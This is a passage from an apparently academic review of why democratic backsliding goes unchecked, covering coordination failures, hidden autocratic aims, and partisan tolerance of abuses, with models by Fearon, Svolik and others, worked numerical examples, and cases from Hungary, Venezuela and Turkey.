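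Fearon uses this to answer a puzzle about earlier theories. If the threat of rebellion can make a ruler hold elections, citizens could apparently skip the elections and threaten to rebel whenever he governs badly. Elections help partly because citizens would struggle to coordinate on that threat, and partly because they can't always distinguish theft from bad luck. Suppose a recession unrelated to the ruler's conduct hits with probability 1 − α. Without elections, citizens have to rebel in every recession to keep him honest, and they lose c(1 − α) per period on average. With elections, they can vote him out instead and avoid that loss, as long as he believes they would rebel if he stayed after losing.

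On this account, an incumbent who wants to escape control should keep holding elections on schedule and weaken the safeguards around them. Fearon describes rulers who undermine democracy in steps, each "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". They charge one opposition figure with a crime, buy a television station, fill the electoral commission with supporters and add false votes in a few places. Each citizen notices some of these steps, but different citizens notice different ones, and no single day stands out as the time to resist.

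The record in Hungary fits this description well. Orbán held every election on time, and in 2014 his party won more votes than any other. The OSCE's finding of an "undue advantage" gave Hungarians no obvious moment to protest. In Ukraine in 2004, by contrast, election monitors' reports helped set off the mass protests that overturned a fraudulent result. Fearon argues that monitors can protect democracy if they send clear signals. He also cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which found that the incumbent's vote was almost 6 percent lower at polling stations that observers visited in the first round. Her result shows that observers reduce fraud where they are present, but not that their reports help citizens coordinate.

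As broader evidence, Fearon points to how quickly democracy can spread. The share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third in 1989 to almost half in 1992, and 18 of the 31 transitions in those years took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He argues that income and education change too slowly to explain this jump, whereas expectations about what other people will do can change within weeks after a neighboring country sets an example. But many dictators also lost their foreign patrons when the Cold War ended, which could have produced a similar jump without any change in citizens' expectations. Fearon doesn't claim that his models explain how democracy spreads between countries.

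### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how much protest depends on what people believe about each other. Ten citizens live under a ruler who has just committed an outrageous act, and at least six must protest to stop him. Protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by 1, and success raises each protester's payoff by 3. Citizens who stay home get nothing either way. When one citizen is deciding whether to join, each of the other nine has independently seen the act with probability p, and everyone who saw it joins.

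If a given witness joins, the protest succeeds as long as at least five of the other nine join too. If the chance of that is q, joining is worth 3q − 1 to her on average, so she joins if q is more than one third.

| Chance that each of the others saw the act (p) | Chance that at least five of nine join (q) | Average value of joining | Does she join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 2.0 | Yes |
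| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | −0.2 | No |

The tipping point is at a p of about 0.43, so a modest fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to stop a protest that every witness would otherwise have wanted to join. Because p is only what each witness believes, all ten people may have seen the act and still stay home if each thinks that any other person had just a 40 percent chance of seeing it.

The example also shows how small steps help a ruler. Suppose he splits his power grab into five pieces and each citizen has a 40 percent chance of noticing each piece. After the fifth, each citizen has a 92 percent chance of having noticed at least one. That would be more than enough for a protest if everyone treated the fifth piece as the moment to act. But nothing distinguishes it from the other four, and after each piece, a witness who counts only on others who noticed that same piece will stay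 home.

Even when p is 1, meaning everybody knows that everybody saw the act, nobody joining is still an equilibrium. A witness who expects nobody else to join has a q of zero and would lose 1 by joining.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that only participants gain from success. In real life, people who stay home also get to live in a democracy. If all ten gain 3 when the protest succeeds, a witness makes a difference only when exactly five of the others turn out, and the chance of that is at most 0.26, whatever p is. That is below one third, so she stays home unless the ten have agreed beforehand on which six should go. The coordination view therefore works only if people value taking part, for instance out of duty or because they fear their friends will ask where they were.

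### How doubtful acts make people distrust each other

*Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham 2025) divides people by how they would respond to an abuse of power. Conditional defenders value helping to defend democracy if enough others will join them. Free-riders like democracy but would rather let someone else defend it. Antidemocratic partisans tolerate abuses by their own side. A democracy needs many conditional defenders, but even then it can fail if they come to doubt that the others exist.

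Some of that doubt concerns what other people know. A conditional defender may be sure that the government has broken the rules but unsure whether others have noticed. She may also think that others have noticed, but wonder whether they realize that she has. Game theorists call this uncertainty about other people's beliefs higher-order uncertainty. The prosecution of an opposition politician creates a lot of it. Whether the prosecution is an abuse depends on the evidence and on whether prosecutors would have charged a government ally for the same thing, and outsiders can rarely check either.

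Ingham adds an explanation based on people's doubts about each other's motives. It begins with acts of uncertain legitimacy, which comply with the rules of democracy although this isn't widely known or agreed. His main example is the US Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. No written rule required hearings. Senators had always followed a custom of considering such nominees, but Democrats had earlier blocked an unusual number of President Bush's lower-court nominees, so it was arguable whether the custom still existed. Sincere defenders of democracy could therefore disagree about the refusal. But each side could also take the other's reaction as proof that the other cared only about winning, and so wouldn't help in a real emergency.

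Ingham calls this the "seeds-of-doubt" mechanism. In the illustrative example, it makes a witness less likely to join a protest. Suppose nine in ten people see the next abuse, but each witness has come to believe that only four in ten of her fellow citizens would defend democracy. When she trusted her fellow citizens, a protest looked almost certain to succeed. Now she puts the chance that any other person joins at 0.36 and the chance of success at 0.19, so she stays home.

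An aspiring autocrat therefore has a reason to look for acts of doubtful legitimacy, even when they gain him little directly. Each time his opponents and his principled supporters quarrel over whether he has broken the rules, they become less likely to work together later. Turkey's 2010 referendum may have had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Liberals who campaigned for the package and CHP members who thought it would hand the courts to the government could each come away doubting the other's commitment to democracy.

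Defenders of democracy can do the same damage by accident. If a politician tries to intimidate an election official, a prosecutor who lets it pass encourages the next attempt, but one who brings charges persuades part of the public that the government is jailing its rivals. Ingham calls this the Democrat's Dilemma and doesn't think restraint is always right.

The seeds-of-doubt mechanism is still a conjecture. Ingham suggests that survey experiments could test whether people who watch others accept an abuse become less confident that those others would resist the next one. He also notes that the approach assumes people are more willing to resist when they expect a bigger crowd, which may not always hold. In an experiment he cites, by Cantoni and colleagues around a 2016 march in Hong Kong, students who learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had thought became less likely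 to go themselves, apparently because they felt less needed. Where such free-riding dominates, better information about the size of a protest could shrink it.

### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested Weingast's game on 522 students at two universities, including some from an earlier study. Each group had one leader and two responders. The instructions used neutral labels, so nobody knew that the game was about tyranny. After each round, everyone learned what everyone else had done.

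When the students met new partners every round and could not communicate, leaders exploited at least one responder in 92.5 percent of the later rounds. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds lowered the rate to 67.4 percent. Letting responders privately signal to each other whether they intended to resist lowered it to 75.3 percent, even when partners still changed every round. Both changes together lowered it to below 45 percent. The signals were not binding and gave no new information about the leader, so they must have worked by changing what the responders expected of each other.

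The favored responder's signal mattered most. When she didn't signal that she would resist, the two responders resisted together at most 4 percent of the time. When both signaled resistance, they resisted together 48 to 70 percent of the time.

Leaders also learned to punish disloyalty. In the eight-round games where exploitation persisted, a favored responder challenged the leader alone in the first round nine times, and eight times the leader made her the next victim. Cason and Mui then reshuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had defied him. Favored responders resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of resistance and exploitation when a small team made each decision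 instead of one person.

These experiments show that people can fail to resist an abuse that all of them see. But they support a pure coordination explanation less than they first appear to. In the early rounds some leaders tried to exploit both responders at once, so both had a reason to resist and the only difficulty was acting together. The responders defeated them 69 percent of the time, and the leaders soon stopped trying. Resistance mostly failed when the leader had bought one responder off. Two students can coordinate much more easily than two million strangers, but Weingast's game also involves a conflict of interest between the two groups, which better communication can't remove.

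### The mass protests that failed

Large protests are a more serious problem for the view. If opponents lose because they can't get enough people to act at once, a leader should be in trouble once they do. Yet Schedler observed in *What Do We Know About Resistance to Democratic Subversion?* (2019) that most governments that dismantle democracy, including those of Chávez, Erdoğan and Orbán, have faced "massive street protests, to little avail".

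Beissinger compared 24 backsliding democracies in *Civil Society Resistance to Democratic Backsliding* and found that half of the leaders had lost office by the end of 2022. The other half were still in power, after ten years on average, and nearly all of them had faced major waves of protest. In Venezuela, about 2.5 million people joined the "Mother of All Protests" campaign against Maduro in 2017, and he stayed in power for more than eight years afterwards.

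A protest of that size should also count as a public signal. If people had stayed home only because they thought they were alone, the first big demonstration should have drawn many of them out.

Defenders of the coordination view can reply that a crowd isn't the same as k. A leader falls when the people he depends on withdraw their support, and in these countries the missing partners were his own voters, legislators, judges and police. In Weingast's terms, the victims protested in large numbers but the favored group didn't join them. When millions of South Koreans demonstrated against President Park Geun-hye in 2016, dozens of legislators from her own party voted to impeach her, and the constitutional court removed her the following year. Maduro's supreme court and army, by contrast, stayed with him. His attorney general, Luisa Ortega Díaz, broke with him in 2017, but the new constituent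 assembly dismissed her that August and she fled the country. Her treatment resembles that of the favored responders whom leaders singled out in Cason and Mui's experiment.

Some opposition failures also fit this view. According to Beissinger, trade unions and indigenous organizations in Ecuador failed to join forces against Correa, and polarization between secularists and Islamists in Indonesia kept civil society groups from defending anticorruption laws together. Protests can also alienate the people whose help the protesters need. Beissinger notes that huge demonstrations against the AKP in 2007 strengthened the party's support. Ingham's mechanism offers one explanation, since religious voters had reason to suspect that the marchers cared more about secularism than about democracy. The 2002 coup against Chávez probably did similar damage, because his opponents could hardly present themselves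 as defenders of the constitution after some of them had tried to overthrow an elected president.

This reply is weak because it can explain any outcome. Whenever a protest fails, someone must have stayed home, and a theorist can always call that person a missing partner. The failure is one of coordination only if the people who stayed home wanted to stop the leader and held back because they expected too few others to act, rather than because they were content with him.

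A secret ballot offers a rough test of this view. Voting against the leader takes little effort and carries little risk if the ballot really is secret, so a voter who dislikes him doesn't need to know that others will do the same. Chávez won the 2004 recall vote and Orbán's party won the 2022 election, both with more than half of the votes. Biased media and unfair rules helped, especially in Hungary, but it's hard to believe that most of those voters secretly opposed the leader and were waiting for others to act. Beissinger's comparison also suggests that public support helps such leaders stay in power. In all five countries where the leader was unpopular and institutions still limited his power, he lost office, mostly through elections or impeachment. High popularity protected leaders such as India's Narendra Modi from large protests.

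The test doesn't settle the question for everyone. A voter may back the leader for his economic record while disliking what he does to the courts, and a ballot can't separate the two. The Turkish opposition's inability to form a government in 2015 seems not to have been a coordination failure, since the nationalist MHP, which had refused to work with the HDP, later gave Erdoğan the votes for his presidential constitution. Judges and officers, unlike voters, can't defy the government by secret ballot. A judge who would rule against the government if her colleagues did, but not alone, is in the position Fearon describes. Failure to coordinate therefore better explains why officials go along with the leader than why voters do.

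### Where detection and coordination overlap

Failing to see a threat and failing to act together against it overlap as explanations, because acting together depends on common knowledge, which is itself a kind of information. The witness in the illustrative example knows exactly what the ruler did, but she doesn't know what the other nine know. She would learn this from a news broadcast that all ten watched together.

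This is one reason control of the media is so useful to an incumbent. Most readers of Népszabadság probably knew about the new media law before they saw the paper's front-page protest in 2011. They could still learn from the front page that thousands of others had read the same words that morning. After the paper closed in 2016, its former readers could find much of the same news online, but they had less reason to assume that everyone else had seen it.

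Concealment can be partial in the same way. Even when an incumbent can't hide an act from anyone, people may be unsure who else has noticed it or, because his aims are open to dispute, whether others see it as a threat. In the illustrative example, that uncertainty is enough to stop a protest that all ten citizens would have joined. Publicity has limits too, because people also need a shared idea of when to act and who will go first, which can come from an election date or a party that has called a march for Saturday.

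## The view that the acts are public but the aim is hidden

Other scholars argue that many citizens never reach the problem of coordinating against a threat, because they haven't agreed that they face one. They can read a new law without being able to tell what it is for. A bill that changes how a country appoints its judges may be the start of one-man rule or a clumsy attempt to speed up the courts, and the text could be the same in both cases. On this view, detection fails even though the act is public.

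In a talk reported by The Stanford Daily (2021), the political scientist Monika Nalepa said that "voters would not knowingly support an autocrat." The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a related point about people who defend democracy professionally. They know how to recognize a violent takeover or a totalitarian ideology, but they often disagree about whether there is any threat when a leader's steps look legal.

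### The closet autocrat and the ideologue

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model an election in which the leader is either an ideologue or a closet autocrat. An ideologue wants a radical policy and needs weaker checks on his power to carry it out. A closet autocrat wants the same policy, but he also values weaker checks because he can use them to gain more power later. The leader knows which he is, but voters know only the probability, α, that he is a closet autocrat.

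The leader first proposes an institutional reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1. The size determines how far he can then move policy from the status quo at 0. Both kinds of leader want policy at 1, while voters want it at some point β in between. After seeing the reform, voters either keep the leader or replace him with a challenger who would leave policy at 0.

Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, restate the model with simple payoffs. Voters lose the square of the distance between the policy and β, and they lose a further ρ² if the leader turns out to be a closet autocrat. If both kinds of leader propose the same reform, keeping the leader costs voters (ρ − β)² + αρ² on average, and replacing him costs them β². They therefore keep him as long as

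ρ ≤ 2β/(1 + α).

Suppose β is 0.3 and α is 0.2. Voters then tolerate any reform up to 0.5. Both kinds of leader want as much as they can get, so both propose 0.5, and voters learn nothing from the proposal. If the leader is an ideologue, voters lose 0.04, less than the 0.09 they would have lost under the challenger. If he is a closet autocrat, they lose 0.29 and regret their vote. Voters re-elect an autocrat one time in five, even though they dislike autocracy and make no mistakes.

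Voters tolerate larger reforms when they want more change or think closet autocrats are rare. Grillo and colleagues infer that established democracies may be more vulnerable, all else equal, because people there hardly expect their leaders to turn autocratic. Voters can protect themselves by setting a lower limit on reforms, but they may have to give up some of the policy they want. If an autocrat did ten times as much harm in the example, the limit would fall to 0.2, and the leader could no longer reach the 0.3 that voters prefer.

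Deception and acceptance are harder to separate in the model than in Nalepa's remark. With the original payoffs, even voters who were certain that the leader was an autocrat would accept a reform of up to 0.3, because they like the policy enough to put up with him.

Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports their model. After the Law and Justice party won power there in 2015, it replaced many judges and said it was clearing the remnants of communism out of the courts. An ideologue who sincerely hated that legacy might have acted much like a leader who wanted obedient judges.

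The model also assumes that the leader has a settled aim from the start. But Cleary and Öztürk argue that leaders who attack other institutions may not at first intend to overturn democracy, and that some act from weakness, because they have few allies in the legislature and distrust their opponents. If a leader has no such intent at first, there is no hidden plan to detect, and a citizen who judged him harmless in his first year may have been right at the time.

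### How much people learn from each step

People learn slowly from ambiguous acts. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new leader is a closet autocrat rather than an ideologue. The leader then replaces the head of the public broadcaster, a step that closet autocrats always take and ideologues take 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 such leaders, all 20 autocrats and 64 of the 80 ideologues would take this step. The chance that a leader who has taken it is an autocrat is therefore 20 in 84, or about 24 percent.

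| What the leader has done | Share of ideologues who would do the same | Chance that he is a closet autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.20 |
| One ambiguous step | 80% | 0.24 |
| Five ambiguous steps | 33% | 0.43 |
| One blatant step | 5% | 0.83 |

After five ambiguous steps, the citizen should still think the leader is more likely an ideologue than an autocrat. It would take fourteen such steps to make her as suspicious as one blatant step would.

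Even this result assumes that she carries her estimate forward from one law to the next. If she judges each new law on its own, starting again from 20 percent, her estimate never rises above 24 percent. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If they belong to one package, so that any ideologue who takes the first step will take the rest, she learns nothing from the last four.

But a combination of steps can also reveal more than the table suggests. Perhaps most ideologues would take any one of the five steps, but only one in twenty would take them all. Taking all five would then be as strong a sign as taking the blatant step. Hungary's government defended its media law by finding a counterpart for each provision somewhere in the European Union, which invited people to judge the provisions one at a time. It would have been better to ask how many member states had adopted all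 of them together.

People who start with different suspicions can watch the same events and still disagree. After the five ambiguous steps, a supporter who started at 2 percent is at 6 percent, and an opponent who started at 60 percent is at 82. They may also interpret the steps differently. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, another Polish survey experiment, found that people saw their own party's motives for changing checks and balances as benign and the other side's as malicious.

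### Ordinary laws as cover

A closet autocrat has good reason to choose steps that an ideologue would also take. Varol (2015) calls this way of ruling stealth authoritarianism. Twentieth-century dictators tortured dissidents, jailed journalists and shut down courts and legislatures. After the Cold War, open repression brought more trouble from abroad, and a new generation of leaders turned to legal tools that democracies also use. They sue critical journalists for libel instead of jailing them, prosecute opponents under existing criminal laws, and write election rules that look neutral.

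Varol opens with a line from Óscar Benavides, a former president of Peru: "For my friends, everything. For my enemies, the law." The law used against enemies may be a good one. A politician who sues a newspaper for libel may have a strong case, and readers can't judge it unless they know whether the article was true. Any abuse may show only in the pattern of who sues whom and who wins, which can't be seen in a single judgment. "Stealth" therefore describes the purpose of these acts better than the acts themselves, which often take place in open court.

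### Why people discount warnings

Opposition parties, journalists and courts can warn citizens about what a leader is doing, but they first have to decide how sure they need to be. According to Cleary and Öztürk, opponents who dismiss a real threat may later regret not having taken a stand, while those who fight a harmless measure waste their resources and may provoke the leader into going further.

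In the illustrative example, suppose that missing an autocrat is four times as bad as raising a false alarm. Opponents should then resist once they think the chance that the leader is an autocrat is above 20 percent, and a single ambiguous step raises it to 24 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they should wait until the chance passes 50 percent, which takes seven steps. So uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. But opponents who sound the alarm at 24 percent will be wrong about three times in four, and people may stop listening to them.

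The opposition also has selfish reasons to raise false alarms. *A Republic, If You Can Keep It* (Miller 2021) models citizens who can't see whether the incumbent has abused his power. The opposition has imperfect evidence and can call people out to protest. If the protest topples the incumbent, the opposition takes office, so it gains from calling every act a power grab. Citizens know this and discount what the opposition says.

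Democracy can still survive in this model, in an equilibrium where incumbents avoid abuses, the opposition calls for protest only when an abuse occurs, and enough citizens respond to deter both sides. Grillo and colleagues explain that this works only if each side has a reasonable chance of winning elections. An opposition with no hope of winning will too often allege abuses that haven't happened, and an incumbent who expects accusations whatever he does has less reason to behave. An incumbent who is sure to lose is tempted to grab power because he can't stay in office any other way.

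In Miller's model, citizens' support for democracy can sometimes endanger it. If people readily protest when they hear that democracy is in danger, the opposition can bring down a government with a false alarm and will be tempted to try. Accurate media and weak partisanship reduce the problem. In extensions of the model, incumbents respond by spreading fake news and inflaming partisan feeling.

Venezuela's opposition damaged its own credibility in this way. During the 1998 campaign, opponents of Hugo Chávez ran an advertisement with faked audio of him making violent threats. After that and the 2002 coup, Venezuelans had some reason to distrust the warning in 2004 that he was about to pack the supreme court, although it was accurate.

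An incumbent can even benefit from a false alarm. Grillo and colleagues summarize a 2023 model by Grillo and Prato in which voters judge a leader's policies against what they had feared he would do. A fairly moderate leader can start to weaken the checks on his power, then choose a milder policy than voters expected and gain support from their relief. If some leaders do this, an alarming first step is weaker evidence that a leader is an autocrat.

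Independent media face a similar difficulty to a rival party, though they might seem more trustworthy. Li, Raiha and Shotts (2022) model alternative media that may accuse a leader falsely. If these outlets are very unreliable, voters ignore them, and autocrats win re-election with the help of propaganda. If the outlets are somewhat more reliable, voters listen, but competent leaders worry about false accusations. Voters then vote based only on the accusations and no longer hold leaders accountable for their policies.

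Citizens may also suspect that a watchdog, such as a newspaper or an anticorruption commission, is trying to bring down the leader. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer 2026) describes a model of this by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo. In the model, an incumbent can subvert democracy, take care to avoid wrongdoing, or do something harmless that looks suspicious. Luo's example of the third is Donald Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore.

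If citizens remove any incumbent whom a watchdog criticizes, incumbents avoid even harmless acts that might look bad. Anyone who still attracts criticism has probably done something wrong, so citizens are right to trust the criticism. But if citizens ignore watchdogs, incumbents have no reason to avoid suspicious-looking acts. Honest watchdogs then have to work out which acts are real abuses, and they become cautious to protect their credibility. Malicious watchdogs don't, so a larger share of the criticism citizens hear comes from them, which Gulotty and Luo call the fake news effect.

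A second illustrative example shows how more careful watchdogs can leave citizens with less reason to believe criticism. Suppose 1,000 suspicious acts become public, and 100 of them are real abuses. Malicious watchdogs handle a tenth of the acts, including ten of the abuses, and condemn everything. Honest watchdogs handle the rest. If they are moderately careful, they might catch 54 of their 90 abuses and wrongly condemn 16 harmless acts. Citizens then hear 170 criticisms, of which 64, or 38 percent, are justified. If the honest watchdogs become so careful that they report only nine abuses and never condemn a harmless act, citizens hear 109 criticisms, of which 19, or 17 percent, are justified. Citizens who can't tell the honest watchdogs from the malicious ones then have less reason to believe any criticism, even though every criticism from the honest ones is justified.

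Thaksin Shinawatra of Thailand survived in office by disputing his accusers' motives. In 2001, just after winning a landslide election, he faced a ban from politics for failing to declare some of his assets. He called the omission an honest mistake, and his lawyers accused the anticorruption commission of bias. The Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven. Richard Nixon, by contrast, tried to keep Watergate secret and lost office after investigators exposed it. Thaksin had less need of secrecy because enough people doubted the commission.

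### Capoccia's temporal paradox

If people need time to work out what a leader is doing, he can use that time to entrench himself. Capoccia (2026), in *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, calls this a temporal paradox. Opponents have many ways to stop an illiberal leader early on, when they can't be sure he is a threat, but they have lost many of those options by the time they can be sure.

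Capoccia presents this as two lines on a graph. The line for how much the leader's actions have revealed about him rises over time, while the line for the remedies still open to his opponents falls as he harasses independent media, intimidates judges and restricts protest. Opponents can act together once the first line reaches some threshold, but by then they have fewer remedies left, and the acts that finally convinced them are often the same ones that took away their means of responding.

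Turkey's constitutional referendums of 2010 and 2017 show how a leader's aim can become clear only after opposing him has become harder. In 2010 the opposition could campaign freely, but many liberals saw the changes to the courts as progress. By 2017 Erdoğan's aim was plain, but the leaders of the HDP, an opposition party, were in jail and the country was under a state of emergency.

The first line rises slowly partly because moderate voters, civil servants, soldiers and police often accept a reform as legitimate if the government followed the proper procedure. Some reforms are also too technical for most people to follow, and governments bundle harmful changes with good ones, as the AKP did in 2010.

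Capoccia stresses that opponents need information they can use in public. It isn't enough for party leaders to know privately that the government is dangerous. If three or four opposition parties could win only by forming an alliance, each would immediately have to make painful compromises and would lose votes from supporters who dislike the other parties. The benefit, saving democracy, looks doubtful to anyone who doesn't yet see a threat. A party leader who pushes for the alliance anyway may split her party or lose her job, so even if she is personally convinced, she waits.

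As public evidence accumulates, these leaders' party members and voters become willing to accept an alliance that they would have rejected a year earlier, even if the leaders' own views don't change. A confidential report that convinced every party leader in the country would achieve little if none of them could show it to their supporters. This problem overlaps with the lack of common knowledge, but the party leaders could all know one another's views and still be unable to form an alliance, because their supporters don't yet believe there is a threat.

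Opponents can act sooner if they have evidence beyond the leader's own conduct, such as the experience of other countries. When Benjamin Netanyahu's government set out to weaken Israel's courts in 2023, its opponents pointed to Hungary and Poland, where the opposition had been slow to react to similar reforms. Mass demonstrations went on for more than 40 weeks, and the government suspended its plans. Capoccia uses Israel to show how foreign comparisons help, but Netanyahu's government had also announced its main proposals together within days of taking office. That was a much clearer sign than a series of small changes would have been, so the protests might have been large even without the comparison. The success was also partial, because in March 2025 parliament passed a law changing how Israel selects its judges.

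*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele 2018) likewise argues that people can learn to spot leaders who use the law to dismantle democracy, because these leaders copy tactics from one another. In the illustrative example, someone who knows these tactics can recognize the combination of steps early, without waiting for all fourteen. But this helps only if others accept the comparison with other countries. Supporters of the government can reply that their country is nothing like Hungary, and a watchdog that draws the parallel too often runs into the problem Gulotty and Luo describe.

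Journalists can also expose what politicians say in private. In early 2024, German reporters revealed that senior members of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland had met extremists to discuss the mass "repatriation" of migrants and of German citizens of foreign origin. Large demonstrations followed, and the party's poll numbers dropped for a while. Most of Capoccia's examples of such exposure involve parties that have not yet governed, whose aims are harder to judge because they have no record in office.

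Opponents also act faster if they already have institutions they can use. Capoccia lists independent courts, a civil service loyal to the constitution, and parties that are well established locally. Where people distrust the judges, or where parties exist mainly on television, opponents have to build these institutions first while the leader continues to gain power.

### Leaders who announced their aims

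One objection to this view is that some leaders announced their aims. Capoccia limits the temporal paradox to new challengers and to incumbents from mainstream politics who showed no illiberal intentions while in opposition. Chávez fits neither group well, because he had already led a failed coup. In *Backsliding by Surprise*, Kronick, Plunkett and Rodriguez (2022) studied his rhetoric and historical voting patterns and found that his 1998 campaign emphasized his plan to remake Venezuela's institutions. He won with support from across the social classes and the traditional parties. Orbán spoke before the 2010 election of one party dominating politics for up to twenty years, and Erdoğan openly campaigned for a stronger presidency.

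Defenders of the hidden-aim view can reply that people discount such announcements because they know politicians exaggerate. Pearls and Irritations' *Trump’s trolling is not a sideshow. It is a democratic strategy* describes how people excuse a leader's outrageous comments as "just trolling", which makes it harder to hold him to account. When a leader also contradicts himself, as Chávez did when he promised to leave office within five years, voters can believe whichever statement they prefer.

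The reply is stronger when the leader announces a reform but says its purpose is democratic. Kronick and colleagues argue that candidates like Chávez present the removal of checks as "deepening democracy", which can appeal to people who disagree about almost everything else. Many Venezuelans who wanted a new constitution just wanted to get rid of a discredited political class. If sincere democrats and secret autocrats would both have called for a constituent assembly, voters couldn't tell from that promise which kind of leader Chávez was.

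Taken too far, this reply would mean that no evidence could count against the view, since it could blame secrecy when people miss a hidden aim and discounting when the aim is open. We can test the view by looking at when people supported the leader. If it is right, uncertainty about his aims should matter most in his first years and fade as his record grows, at least among people who don't dismiss every critic as malicious.

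By that standard, the view explains Venezuela in 1999 and Turkey in 2010 much better than it explains later votes. The constitutional changes that Turks approved in 2017 spelled out the president's new powers, so voters didn't have to guess his motives to see what he would gain. In December 2007, after almost nine years of Chávez's government, Venezuelans refused to lift the limit on his re-election. Fourteen months later they agreed to lift it. They can't have learned much about his character in between, so the result probably changed for other reasons. The second proposal dropped the rest of his unpopular 2007 package, and it also let governors and mayors run again, giving them a reason to campaign for it.

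## The view that enough people see the threat and accept it

By February 2009 Venezuelans had watched Chávez govern for ten years, and 55 percent of voters still chose to let him keep running for president. Another explanation of why power grabs go unstopped is that voters like these can see what the leader is doing and may dislike it, but like the alternative even less. If enough people feel that way, the leader's opponents could lose even if they were perfectly informed and coordinated.

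People can accept a power grab in this sense without wanting a dictatorship. The political scientist Milan Svolik has asked people in about 20 countries to choose between invented candidates, some of whom propose something undemocratic. In The Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), he says it is very hard to find any group of voters that rewards such proposals. Most people count them against a candidate but often vote for him anyway because they care more about something else.

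### Polarization and the price of switching sides

Svolik (2017), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, models an election in which voters' preferred policies lie along a line from left to right. The incumbent offers policy xA, on the right, and the challenger offers xB, on the left. The incumbent also chooses µ, the lead he gains by manipulating the election, so a µ of 0.1 adds ten percentage points to his margin. A voter whose preferred policy is xi receives

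−(xi − xA)² − γµ² if the incumbent wins, and

−(xi − xB)² if the challenger wins.

The squared terms measure her loss when the winner's policy differs from the one she wants, and the loss grows faster the further away the policy is. γµ² is her loss from unfair elections. Svolik calls γ "civic virtue", meaning how strongly voters object to manipulation, and he gives every voter the same γ. Partisans in the model therefore care about democracy as much as moderates do, and they tolerate more manipulation only because they would lose more by switching sides.

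Suppose the platforms are at 0.25 and −0.25, γ is 2, and voters are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If the incumbent sets µ at 0.2, every voter loses 0.08 from the manipulation. A moderate at 0.05 gains only 0.05 from having the incumbent's policies instead of the challenger's, so she stops supporting him, while a voter at 0.4 gains 0.40 and stays. The incumbent loses everyone between 0 and 0.08, but the manipulation more than makes up for those losses.

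The incumbent's best choice balances the votes he steals against the moderates he drives away. Svolik finds that it is

µ = (xA − xB) / 2γ(1 − π),

up to a maximum of one half, where π is the share of voters at the two ends of the line. In the example, the best µ is 0.125 if voters are spread evenly. If half of them move to the two ends, it doubles to 0.25, because there are fewer moderates to lose. The formula also shows that he can cheat more when the candidates' platforms are further apart.

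A fairly small group of centrists can stop him. Voters exactly midway between the platforms lose nothing by switching, so they all leave him at the first sign of manipulation. With the numbers above, manipulation stops benefiting him once such voters make up about 7 percent of the electorate.

Voters also give up less by switching if the challenger moves toward the incumbent on policy, because manipulation is then the main difference between the two. Svolik saw this in Péter Magyar, Orbán's main opponent in Hungary's 2026 election. A conservative who had left Fidesz, Magyar promised less corruption and more democracy without being much more liberal than Orbán. But adding an alternative with similar policies may not be enough. Grillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederiksen in which British voters could choose a third party instead of an incumbent who manipulated elections. Some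 did, but most of them would otherwise have switched to the main opposition, and the total number of defectors didn't rise.

Svolik tested his idea on Venezuelans in late 2016. Respondents chose between a left-wing candidate who would expand Chávez's welfare programs and a right-wing one who would close them. When both promised impartial members for the supreme court and electoral commission, the right-wing candidate got about 42 percent. That share rose by 17 points when the left-wing candidate proposed to leave the two partisan bodies as they were, and fell by 13 when the right-wing candidate proposed this. Most of the voters who switched were moderates, as Svolik's model predicts. Voters on the far left barely changed their choices, but Svolik cautions that this may partly be an artifact, since almost none of them supported the right-wing candidate to begin with.

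Losing that many votes would defeat most candidates. Svolik calculates that the undemocratic candidate would have lost unless his control of the two bodies unfairly gave him at least 9 percent of the vote. Voters did punish him, but an incumbent could manipulate an election openly and still win if the manipulation gained him enough votes.

These voters might have failed to recognize the proposals as undemocratic. To check, Svolik first asks respondents to rate practices in an unnamed foreign country, such as a prime minister prosecuting a journalist who accused him of corruption. About fifteen minutes later, they choose between candidates, one of whom proposes the same practice. Svolik finds that most people who vote for that candidate had already called the practice undemocratic. *Democracy in America*, which applies the theory to the United States, concludes that even people who value democracy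 may act as partisans first. But a survey describes the abuse in a single sentence, while real citizens have to work out what a long bill is for. The experiments show that people will knowingly make the trade when it is put to them plainly, but they are weaker evidence of how often people face it in that form.

Voters may also keep a leader who threatens democracy because they consider him more competent or less corrupt than his rivals, not just because they prefer his policies. By 2010, Hungary's governing Socialists had discredited themselves through a leaked recording in which their leader admitted lying to voters. Some Hungarians may even have considered Orbán the more democratic choice. Svolik warns that people are good at inventing such justifications afterwards, but this one had some basis in 2010, since the Socialists had lied and Orbán had not yet written his constitution.

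### Voters who value democracy only as a tool

The voters in Svolik's model dislike unfair elections for their own sake. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2019) shows that people without this dislike may still defend democracy, because it lets them replace a government when a better one comes along.

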